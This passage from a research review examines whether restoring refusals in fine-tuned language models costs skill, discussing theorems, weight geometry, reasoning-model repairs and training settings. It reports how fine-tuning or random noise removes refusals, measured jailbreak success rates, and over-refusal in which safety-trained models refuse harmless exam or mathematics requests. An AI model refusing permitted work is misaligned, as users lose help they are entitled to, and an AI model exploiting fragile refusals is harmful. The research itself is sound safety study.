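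In Theorem 3, L is how steeply the safety loss can change near the original model, so a tighter limit on distance gives a better guarantee of safety. In Theorem 4, g is the task gradient at the original model and M limits how sharply the task loss curves within distance ε of it. The proof of Theorem 4 works only if ε is at least ‖g‖/M, but the theorem as printed omits this condition. Its guarantee therefore never gets worse as ε shrinks, because any M that holds in a larger neighbourhood also holds in a smaller one. That can't be right, since a model can hardly improve if its weights can hardly move. When ε is below ‖g‖/M, the same argument guarantees an improvement of ε‖g‖ − Mε²/2. With ‖g‖ = 2 and M = 4, the full guarantee is 0.5 nats and requires an ε of 0.5, while an ε of 0.1 guarantees only 0.18 nats. With this correction, a tighter limit gives a better guarantee of safety and a worse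 one of skill.

However, all four theorems give upper bounds on the gaps, and a true gap of zero would satisfy Theorem 2 whatever the bound. Proving that a loss is unavoidable would require a lower bound, which the paper does not provide.

Theorem 2 may even support the view that safety and skill compete. Its proof compares the trained model with a hypothetical model that gives the task reply to every request in the task data and the safe reply to every request that appears only in the safety data. The stated assumption is that the model can learn each set of replies, but the proof needs a single setting of the weights that produces both. Anyone who thinks skill and safety are incompatible would deny that such a setting exists. So for requests that the datasets do not share, the theorem assumes that skill and safety are compatible.

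Some loss is unavoidable when the datasets give different replies to the same request, because no model can both answer and refuse it. Suppose the shared request in the example above also has probability 0.1 in the task data. A perfectly flexible model would then mix the two replies in the ratio 2 to 1, and its capability gap would be above zero but no more than 0.1 × ln 1.5, or about 0.04 nats. This loss comes from a conflict between instructions, and adding weights would not remove it. Benign fine-tuning rarely involves such a conflict. A set of school mathematics problems, for example, contains no requests for malware.

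The conflict is more likely where harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used a form of the mixing method. Training Mistral on supplied replies lowered its ASR and raised its over-refusal by just over 50 points each, while its scores on code, German summaries and science questions hardly changed. Training it instead to match the original model's output probabilities lowered ASR by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. In both cases, over-refusal rose by about as much as ASR fell. Two averages from one model are limited evidence, but they look more like a real trade-off than the changes in task scores do.

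Chen and colleagues' own experiments also show competition, though not over safety. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions with replies from GPT-4, which served as the alignment data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on other tasks, varying λ from 0.1 to 0.9. As the fit to Orca improved, the fit to the new task worsened. The capability gap was smallest for code editing, which has least in common with Orca. The distance limit kept the model close to Orca but held back learning of the new task more than mixing did. None of these measurements involved refusals, so they show only that two sets of ordinary instructions can compete. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, including Chen, examines real safety data and how similar they are to the fine-tuning data.

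### Do safety and skill share directions?

Stronger evidence for competition comes from studying the weights directly. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether any set of directions in the weights serves safety alone. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, as Safe LoRA does for its projection, and ranked the directions of the difference by strength. They then fine-tuned all the weights of five aligned Llama and Qwen models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples.

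Next, the researchers kept only the part of each update that lay along the strongest alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should matter for harmful training and not for mathematics. The table shows how much of each update's full effect remained when they kept half of the directions. The figures are calculated from their accuracy scores on school mathematics and their harmfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5.

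| Model | Gain in mathematics kept: strongest, random directions | Rise in harmfulness kept: strongest, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52%, 39% | 56%, 43% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60%, 50% | 52%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57%, 43% | 69%, 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36%, 27% | 49%, 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29%, 14% | 44%, 22% |

The strongest alignment directions carried more of both effects, on harm and on mathematics, than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, in which any update has a large effect. That seems broadly right, but the directions may matter somewhat more for safety than for skill. In four of the five models, the strongest directions carried about twice as much of the harm as random ones, and in most of those four their advantage for mathematics was smaller. The mathematics figures are rough, though, because in three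 models the difference is a single point of accuracy.

They also fine-tuned models on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were harmful, then deleted the strongest alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Skill fell faster than when they deleted random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate, so this was a poor way to make the model safer.

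Another test compared the main directions of two updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the k₁ and k₂ main directions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 for perpendicular sets and 1 for identical ones. Two random sets of 10 directions in a 100-dimensional space would score about 0.1. All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance. In the aligned models, the mathematics update and the harmful update overlapped most. When the researchers gave base models their own safety training, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

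This is the best geometric evidence that safety and skill use the same parts of a model, but it doesn't show that they compete for those parts. The overlap score measures shared directions and ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse overlap completely. Two updates could share every direction and still help each other.

The home-made safety training was also weak. It lowered Llama-2's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74. Because the update added so little safety, it may be weak evidence of where safety is in the weights.

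Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much the weights had changed along them, but a direction with a small change could still matter a great deal for refusals. Kim and colleagues had some success in protecting refusals by freezing coordinates, which they chose instead by how sensitive the safety loss was to each one.

### Safety updates that stay out of the way

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by adding safety to models that already had other abilities. They trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past refusals), each paired with a safe reply, and used no general data. The table compares LoRA with training all the weights, using attack success rate (ASR) on a different set of jailbreaks.

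| Model | ASR (%): original, all weights, LoRA | General exam, MMLU (%): original, all weights, LoRA | Competition mathematics (%): original, all weights, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1, 0.1, 7.8 | 70.4, 67.2, 69.5 | 71.2, 60.4, 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3, 0.1, 0.5 | 54.5, 9.3, 53.5 | 45.8, 32.6, 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7, 0.0, 7.2 | 56.8, 6.3, 53.4 | 10.0, 0.4, 12.6 |

Training all the weights on refusals pushed two models' exam scores far below the 25% that guessing would give. The models were probably refusing the questions, and the researchers did find frequent refusals of harmless requests when they read the replies. LoRA training achieved most of the same safety with little loss of ability, though Mistral lost 3.4 points on the exam. Llama's safety tax was large when all the weights were trained and nearly zero with LoRA, which counts against the idea that the weights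 could not hold both safety and skill.

To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared the eight strongest input directions of each safety update with the eight strongest of the original weights. The largest cosine among the 64 pairs was typically under 0.1 for LoRA and over 0.4 for training all the weights. They infer that LoRA puts safety in a nearly orthogonal subspace, where it does not interfere with existing abilities.

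LoRA's low figure is not far above chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the largest of 64 cosines between random directions would be around 0.04. An update can also affect ordinary requests even if its directions are perpendicular to the strongest directions of W₀, because real inputs need not follow those of W₀. For an input x, the updated layer computes W₀x + ΔWx, and the second term is zero only if x has no component along the update's directions.

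Mou and colleagues have more direct evidence from the model's internal activity. LoRA changed the weights of most layers more than training all the weights did, yet it shifted this activity less on harmless requests and more on jailbreaks, so the update was evidently selective. In Llama, LoRA updates trained on finance or code reduced general performance more than the safety update did, and their directions were closer to those of the original weights.

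However, none of these comparisons involved a newly learned skill. The original weights contain what a model could do before fine-tuning, while the dispute about restoration is about what fine-tuning added. A safety update could avoid the strongest directions of the original weights and still interfere with a recent update for mathematics.

### Orthogonal only at the start

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), by Max Springer and colleagues, argues that even a perfectly orthogonal start offers little protection. Write g for the task gradient at the original model and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

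−t g + (t²/2) H g + smaller terms

The first term may avoid every direction that matters for safety. But the curvature of the task loss bends the path, which adds a second term that may point straight into those directions.

Springer and colleagues set out three conditions under which this happens. Safety must be sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, the task gradient must start out nearly perpendicular to those directions, and the curvature must bend the path towards them. The weights then drift into the sensitive directions in proportion to t², where t is training time. The safety loss grows with the square of that drift, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. At that rate, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

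An invented model with two weights shows the mechanism. Training starts from u = 0 and v = 0, with

task loss = ½(u − 1)² + cuv + ½v²
safety loss = ½λv²

where λ now stands for how sensitive safety is to v. At the start only u moves, because the task loss has no slope in v. As u grows, the term cuv creates a slope, and v drifts to about −ct²/2. The safety loss is then about λc²t⁴/8.

In the same example, suppose training on the task runs to the end and a repair then sets v back to zero while keeping u at its best value for the task. The model keeps a share 1 − c² of the improvement in task loss, which is 84% for c = 0.4 and 99% for c = 0.1. This share depends only on c, the strength of the coupling between safety and the skill. But the early damage depends on λc², and so largely on λ, the sensitivity of safety. The damage is the same for λ = 50 with c = 0.4 as for λ = 800 with c = 0.1. Refusals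 can therefore be extremely fragile while hardly competing with the skill.

The general proof is incomplete because it drops an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, though extra conditions might fix this. A more serious problem is that the theorem describes training that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions but can later drift into them. A method such as GuardSpace keeps the whole update out of a chosen set of directions, so it prevents drift into that set. In the two-weight example, holding v at zero throughout training still keeps 84% of the improvement when c = 0.4.

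Springer and colleagues reply that the sensitive directions rotate during training, so a fixed projection goes out of date. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove that the rotation does harm. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuned models largely keep the shape of their loss on harmful content, which suggests that the rotation may be modest. If the rotation does matter, a method can recompute the directions during training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this for the reverse problem, periodically refreshing the directions it protects to preserve general ability during safety training.

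The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had a Gemini model score the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. When all the weights were trained, Llama's score rose from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77 after training on ordinary tasks, to 3.65 on bad medical advice, and to 4.51 on openly harmful data. The researchers also calculated how much each model's final update overlapped with directions to which safe replies were sensitive. This overlap was mostly higher for the datasets that did more damage, except for 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected as harmful to safety.

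With LoRA, the overlap did not clearly track the damage. Llama's score after LoRA training on chat summaries or school mathematics was 1.10, slightly better than before, although the researchers report that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. They didn't measure how strongly curvature bends the path, because that required too much computation. The overlap score measures only where an update ended up, so it can't show whether curvature took it there.

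An earlier experiment also fits the theory badly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on chat summaries, they prevented most of the loss of refusals just by raising the learning rate gradually at first. Springer and colleagues idealise training as a series of infinitely small steps, and under that assumption a slow start delays the model's progress along a path but doesn't change the path. Most of the damage in Qi and colleagues' run therefore probably came from early steps that were avoidably large.

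The mechanism does not have to be specific to safety either. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues use "fine-tuning spillover" to mean unexpected changes to unrelated behaviour after training on a few examples, and they propose a geometric explanation for it. If the loss of refusals is one of many such changes, the curved path is a form of general disturbance.

### What cheap repair means on each account

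These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues compared one update with another, Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the original weights, and Springer and colleagues followed the path of training. A safety update and a mathematics update could share many directions and still both avoid the strongest directions of the original weights. The training methods differed too. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights, and when Mou and colleagues did the same, they also found that safety was not orthogonal to the rest of the model.

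If safety and skill share directions, deleting those directions should damage both, so it is hard to explain how deletion could restore safety with little loss of skill. Yet Safe LoRA did this in one test, recovering most of the lost safety and keeping nearly all of the new skill. Repair by further training is easier to explain, because training can change the model's behaviour on harmful requests without deleting a whole direction. If such training restores safety with almost no loss of skill, the two can't have conflicted much in the directions they share. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) gives a partial example from guard models, which only detect unsafe content. Benign fine-tuning ruined their safety because task gradients altered the few representations that safety depended on, yet a training method that protected the most sensitive weights brought refusals back to 75% in one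 of the models.

If safety updates are nearly orthogonal to all other updates, repairing safety should take little training. Checking this would also require measuring the overlap between a repair and the earlier task update in the same model.

If curvature bends training towards unsafe weights, a repair can take little training and still not last, because more training on the task may bend the path the same way again. The skill lost in the best possible repair would then fairly measure how strongly safety and the task compete. The one-example repairs lost at most a few percent of the gain from fine-tuning on summaries, database queries and school mathematics. Researchers have measured larger losses in reasoning models.

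## Reasoning models, where restoring safety can cost accuracy

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. This text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, can run to thousands of words and may include mistakes, corrections and fresh starts. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024 but kept its traces hidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with visible traces, in January 2025. DeepSeek and others then trained smaller models on traces like these, a process called distillation. Most of the experiments below use these distilled models.

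Restoring safety is more complicated for reasoning models. A safety example for an ordinary chat model needs only a request and a refusal, but one for a reasoning model usually also needs a reasoning trace, and someone has to decide what that trace should contain.

### The Safety Tax experiment

The strongest experimental evidence that restoring safety can reduce accuracy comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. They trained all its weights on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs (full passes through the data), which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 processors.

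They did this twice. In one run, every example had the same short trace, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, each trace reasoned at length about the specific request. These long traces came from the dataset in *SafeChain* (2025), by Jiang, Xu and colleagues.

The table shows the percentage accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

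| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Repaired with short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Repaired with long safety reasoning | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason (−37% of the new skill retained). The long traces kept 69% of the new skill but recovered only 68% of the lost safety. Chance can't explain the damage from short refusals, since the model trained on them solved 214 fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems.

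Huang and colleagues found similar results in two other 32B reasoning models built on the same original model. Training on short refusals lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's distilled model by 15.2 points and that of a model called LIMO by 14.6. They concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but they tested only supervised training and say that reinforcement learning might give different results.

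One of their results doesn't fit the name "safety tax" well. When they trained LIMO on the long safety traces, its GPQA accuracy fell by 8.1 points, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model became no safer, at least some of the lost accuracy must come from the extra training itself.

### The form of the safety data

Training on the short-refusal data teaches a model to refuse, but also to stop thinking after six words. None of the 1,000 examples pairs a harmless problem with a full solution, so a model trained on them might cut its thinking short on everything or start refusing mathematics problems.

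Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found signs of this in a 7B version of s1.1. Training on the short refusals cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. On GPQA it scored 25.8%, about what guessing gives on four-option questions. Before this training, the model had answered every request in a set that sounded alarming but was harmless. Afterwards it answered just under half, often falling back on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". If it did the same on mathematics problems, some of the lost accuracy came from over-refusal, and the model may still have been able to solve the problems.

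Jiang and colleagues had earlier reported that safety training need not harm reasoning. They took 50,000 requests, had a 70B distilled version of R1 write five replies to each, and kept the 40,000 requests for which Llama Guard judged all five replies safe. More than half of these requests were harmless. After training on one reply per request, the 7B distilled R1 averaged 58.2% on six mathematics and coding tests, up from 53.6%, and the 8B model averaged 54.3%, up from 48.5%.

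The 7B model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 39.0% to 63.4%, but it also rose to 62.2% when the researchers used safe replies without any reasoning. The original model had therefore probably been losing marks for some trivial reason such as formatting. The safety gains were modest. On StrongREJECT, a set of about 310 harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose from 36.4% to 53.4% in the 7B model and from 46.6% to 62.3% in the 8B model.

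Training on replies without reasoning, which GPT-3.5 wrote for the same 40,000 requests, made both models much safer, with at least 95% safe replies on StrongREJECT. But it also cut the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test, from 39.3% to 14.5%, even though many of the requests were harmless.

The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Huang and colleagues trained their models on only 1,000 of SafeChain's harmful requests and none of its harmless ones. Their DeepSeek model, from the same family as the one that wrote the traces, lost only 1.0 point on GPQA. They suggested that safety data reduce accuracy less when they resemble what the model already writes. But that model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the small loss in accuracy came with only a small gain in safety.

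### Switching the thinking on and off

Short refusals may also have made the models safer in an unhelpful way, by leading them to think less before replying. Jiang and colleagues forced each reply to begin with an empty thinking segment, without changing the model's weights. In the 7B distilled R1, this raised the share of safe replies on StrongREJECT from 36.4% to 99.7%.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair based on this observation. The researchers trained a small classifier to copy the refusal decisions of a safe model, such as a reasoning model with its thinking off. They then trained the reasoning model so that the same decisions could be predicted from its internal activity before it wrote any trace. The training data included 5,000 harmful requests and about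 3,000 harmless ones. In the 7B distilled R1, ASR on StrongREJECT fell from 66.0% to 5.4%, and they report reasoning performance comparable to the original model's.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured the switch more carefully in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They gave about 1,640 harmful requests to each size of Qwen3, a family of models with a built-in thinking mode that users can turn off.

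| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off (%) | Unsafe answers, thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7B | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4B | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8B | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The rise in the 8B model narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0535). When Latif and colleagues counted harmful content in the trace as well as the answer, the unsafe rate rose by 5.2 to 13.4 points, a significant increase at every model size. But including the trace gives the judge more text in which to find something harmful, so the figures for answers alone are the fairer comparison.

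These effects are far smaller than those of the empty thinking segment. The 8B model still gave many unsafe answers with thinking off, so thinking is not their only source. More thinking can also make a model safer. When Jiang and colleagues forced the 70B distilled R1 to think longer than usual, its rate of safe replies on StrongREJECT rose from 55.3% to 86.9%.

Still, the switch matters for interpreting *Safety Tax*. Reasoning training changes a model's weights, and it also makes the model think before it answers harmful requests. Part of the rise in harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% may have come from the thinking rather than from damage to whatever produces refusals. If so, short refusals could restore safety largely by getting the model to skip its thinking. That would also explain the loss of accuracy, since the thinking had raised it. One could easily check this by measuring how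 long the repaired model's traces are on mathematics problems.

### Better data and gentler training

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, also used a small number of examples but improved the traces. They gave DeepSeek-R1 about 41,000 harmful requests, each with a written safety policy for that kind of request, and had it reason from the policy to a reply. GPT-4o graded the results, and the researchers selected a varied set of 1,000 from those with full marks.

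They trained all the weights of five distilled R1 models on this set, again for five epochs. Average safety rose by 40 points, while average accuracy on five reasoning tests fell by only 1.1 points. The 7B model lost the most accuracy, 3.0 points, and the 32B model gained 1.3. The traces also helped safety. Without them in the training data, the 7B model's safety score was 79.2% instead of 93.3%.

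So full fine-tuning on 1,000 refusals need not reduce accuracy much. But the quality of the data may not be the only reason, because Wang and colleagues also used a learning rate one-fifth of that in *Safety Tax*, and their models had been trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the safety data. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the same STAR-1 data at the higher rate, its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.7%, a drop of 17 points compared with no more than 3 for Wang and colleagues.

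The converse experiment keeps the bad data and changes the training. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used the short-refusal data from *Safety Tax* to train distilled R1 models of 7B, 8B and 14B with LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and stayed close to their original accuracy in mathematics, science and coding, with slight losses in a few cases. The six-word trace evidently does not ruin reasoning by itself, but does when training can also make large changes to the weights.

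Xue and Mirzasoleiman's explanation is that refusing requires changes in very few directions, whereas full fine-tuning changes many, some of which matter for reasoning. They measured the effective number of directions in the 14B model's full update and found around 40 to 100 in most layers. But when they gave an ordinary instruction-tuned model the same treatment, LoRA was no longer effective. They think this is because instruction following depends on fewer directions than reasoning does. This result is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Mou and colleagues, in which LoRA made three ordinary chat models safer and mostly preserved their general abilities.

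Xie and colleagues changed the data again, but on a different principle. They suspected that safety data do harm when they are unlike the model's own writing. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model that needs repair reword each trace and reply in its own words. If a rewording runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions, the method keeps the original text.

After training on the reworded short refusals, s1.1-7B had an accuracy of 48.7%, compared with 18.5% for the plain version and 57.8% before any repair. The 32B model scored 60.1%, compared with 47.0% and 68.4%. Rewording therefore prevented most of the accuracy loss, leaving a drop of 8 or 9 points. Training the 7B model on the reworded data with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights, eliminated the remaining drop. Accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the starting point, and 98.7%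 of replies were safe.

It is less clear whether the unfamiliar style caused the loss of accuracy. When a model puts "I should not answer this question!" in its own words, it also replaces a fixed formula with something longer and more varied. Rewording added 30.2 points of accuracy with the short refusals and 21.2 with another dataset that follows a set three-step pattern, but only 3.4 with the STAR-1 data, which already contained proper reasoning. I would expect these results if the formulas caused most of the loss.

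Xie and colleagues also point out that the models that were most accurate on MATH500 wrote replies most like the original model's. But a model that has stopped solving the problems will write something different, so the correlation is weak evidence about why accuracy fell.

### Training on rewards

The most elaborate approach is *SAVeR²* (2026), by Sun, Liu and colleagues, which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own traces and answers, and training favours those that score well. For harmful requests, a version of GPT-4o scores whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the trace and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe and useful advice.

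The same training also includes mathematics, coding and general questions with checkable answers. When the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, the method removes the opposing part, much as NeuronGuard does. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss of reasoning depends only on second-order terms, which stay small when the training steps are small.

The table lists these results with those of the other two repairs. Each paper used its own tests, so only rows from the same paper can be compared.

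| Repair and model | Reasoning or general accuracy (%): before, after | Safety score (%): before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 7B | 60.4, 57.4 | 45.4, 93.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, 32B | 74.8, 76.1 | 68.4, 96.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B, all weights | 57.8, 48.7 | 38.3, 96.3 |
| Xie and colleagues, 32B, all weights | 68.4, 60.1 | 27.6, 93.9 |
| Sun and colleagues, 1.5B | 45.9, 47.4 | 31.0, 82.7 |
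| Sun and colleagues, 7B | 65.5, 64.8 | 44.0, 92.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, 14B | 73.4, 73.8 | 65.8, 94.3 |

Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average scores nearly support this, but the changes on individual tests were uneven. The 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, and small gains on other tests offset less than half of that loss. The team also trained the full R1, which has 671 billion weights, and its score on the general exam MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

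The comparison also favors the method, because its training included new reasoning practice that could have replaced some of the ability the safety training removed. The right baseline would be a model given the same practice but no safety training. The gradient correction, which was designed to prevent conflict, seems to have helped only a little. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%, and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7%.

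Latif and colleagues achieved a repair with almost no loss of accuracy using only 30 training requests, half of them harmful. Their subject was VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, and their method was evolution strategies, which needs no gradients. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added random noise to the weights of each, and had a Claude model score the copies' responses. They then updated the weights θ by

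θ(next) = θ + αĝ − αλ(θ − θ(start))

where ĝ is an average of the noise that gives more weight to the copies that scored well, α is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the last term pulls the model back towards its starting weights. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. They removed this prompt for the tests.

The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a loss of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe rate was 13.8% and accuracy was 91.5%, so staying close to those weights improved both safety and accuracy.

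Latif and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result, which comes from one training run on one model. The same Claude model scored both the training responses and the final test, and earlier exploratory runs had used the 200 test requests. They used only one mathematics benchmark and did not adequately test for over-refusal. There was also much less safety to restore than in *Safety Tax*, because VibeThinker's unsafe rate was only about 5 points above that of Qwen2.5-3B. The full run used only 30 requests but generated 90,000 responses, each of which needed a score.

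### Has the tax shrunk to nothing?

Safety has been restored with almost no loss of accuracy on reasoning tests. The losses of 15 to 40 points came from combining formulaic or poorly matched data with full fine-tuning at a fairly high learning rate, and changing either the data or the training removed most of them. In the best results, accuracy changes by about a point in either direction, which these tests are too coarse to distinguish from zero. In the STAR-1 average, for instance, AIME's 30 problems count for as much as 12,102 questions from a general exam, so one AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points.

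Restoring safety still makes reasoning models less useful if we count refusals of harmless requests. Sun and colleagues measured these refusals on three sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The distilled R1 model refused 4.7% of them on average before any repair, 35.0% after training on STAR-1, and 22.3% after SAVeR², which included rewards meant to prevent such refusals. Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless examples to their training data, which raised the share of such requests that two models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%. The models' average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, while their reasoning improved slightly.

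## Whether gains in skill cause the loss of safety

The repairs covered so far show that a model can often have both its new skill and its refusals, but they don't show what removed the refusals. If skill and safety compete for the same weights, then the more skill a model gains, the more safety it should lose. If generic disturbance of the weights is the cause, safety should depend on how large and how rough the changes are, and a model should lose its refusals even if it learned nothing useful from them.

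Ordinary fine-tuning can't show whether a model loses safety because it gains skill or because its weights are disturbed, since a model that trains for longer usually both learns more and moves further from its original weights. Guo and colleagues' models became less safe and also did worse on general exams, which looks like an effect of disturbance, but nobody measured how much skill they had gained.

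### Gentler training on the same data

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind WSR-Tune, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly. They kept the data fixed and varied three training settings. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The batch size is the number of examples whose gradients are averaged at a time. Gradient accumulation combines several batches into one update, which has much the same effect as a larger batch. The researchers gave slow-learning runs extra passes through the data so that a low attack success rate (ASR) would not simply mean the model had learned less.

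Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all made the models safer. After training on Dolly, Llama-2 gave unsafe replies to 15.96% of 520 harmful requests with the usual settings and 4.62% with the best settings. Similar changes to the settings cut the attack success rate from 63.5% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% in Phi-3.

The results of longer training are particularly hard to reconcile with the view that gains in skill cause the loss of safety. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high regardless of how long training continued. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, it apparently fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more passes through the data, while task performance held steady or improved.

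The table gives the main results for Llama-2. MT-Bench is a test of general chat ability, which another model scores from 1 to 10.

| Training | Dolly: ASR (%), MT-Bench | Alpaca: ASR (%), MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 15.96, 4.46 | 18.46, 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.62, 4.89 | 8.08, 4.67 |
| Averaged weights | 2.70, 4.33 | 3.08, 5.38 |
| Penalty on large updates | 14.42, 3.81 | 18.46, 4.13 |

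Task performance was only roughly equal, and MT-Bench is a noisy measure of it. The paper gives the model with an attack success rate of 15.96% an MT-Bench score of 4.46 in one table and 3.88 in another. That difference is larger than the one between the usual and best settings.

MT-Bench may not measure what these models learned, either. When Hsiung and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model on Alpaca, its MT-Bench score fell from 6.68 to 5.96. A model may therefore score higher after fine-tuning because it kept more of its old ability, even if it learned less from the new data. Kim and colleagues do not give the original models' scores, so we can't calculate the gain in skill. Their results show that training settings greatly affect safety, but not that the safer models learned as much as the less safe ones.

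The third row of the table comes from keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ(average, t) = η θ(average, t − 1) + (1 − η) θ(t)

Here θ(t) is the weights after update t, and η is the fraction of the old average kept at each update. Kim and colleagues explain that the average preserves the original model's safety knowledge, but the printed formula doesn't support this. If the average starts at the original weights, their share of it after t updates is ηᵗ. The paper gives η for the Dolly result as 0.25 in one place and 0.1 in another. Even with 0.25, the share is about 0.1% after five updates, and one pass through Dolly takes hundreds. The averaged model should therefore be almost identical to the latest one. Either the actual procedure pulled the weights back towards the original more strongly than the formula does, or something else made the model safer.

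Two further experiments test disturbance more directly. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights, which teaches a model nothing, refusals disappeared while MT-Bench scores were still falling slowly. If they scored these replies by matching refusal phrases, as in their main results, some replies counted as harmful may have been gibberish, but this is still good evidence that disturbance alone can remove refusals. ASR also tended to rise with the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights. But directly penalizing large updates barely helped on Dolly and did not help on Alpaca, so distance alone is a poor explanation.

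### Comparing models that learned equally well

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared models at equal performance on the new task, though they measured the loss of general abilities, not of refusals. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, using supervised fine-tuning on supplied replies in some runs and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers in others. At the same level of new skill, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised ones lost a good deal. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised training came with sharp losses in other abilities.

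So skill gained does not by itself determine what a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues found a better predictor in how far the model's replies to the new task had moved:

shift = average over task requests of KL(original ‖ fine-tuned)

The most thorough test used a small image network trained to tell odd digits from even ones. The shift in its outputs explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of the size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the shift in outputs explained 71%. Reinforcement learning keeps this shift small because the model practises on replies it was already fairly likely to write. In another test, supervised training on replies from a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself, so the replies seem to matter more than the algorithm.

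If refusals behave like other abilities, this supports the explanation that safety is lost through generic disturbance. But the size of the disturbance should then be judged by how much the model's writing changes, since a big change to the weights may do little damage if the model still writes much as it did before.

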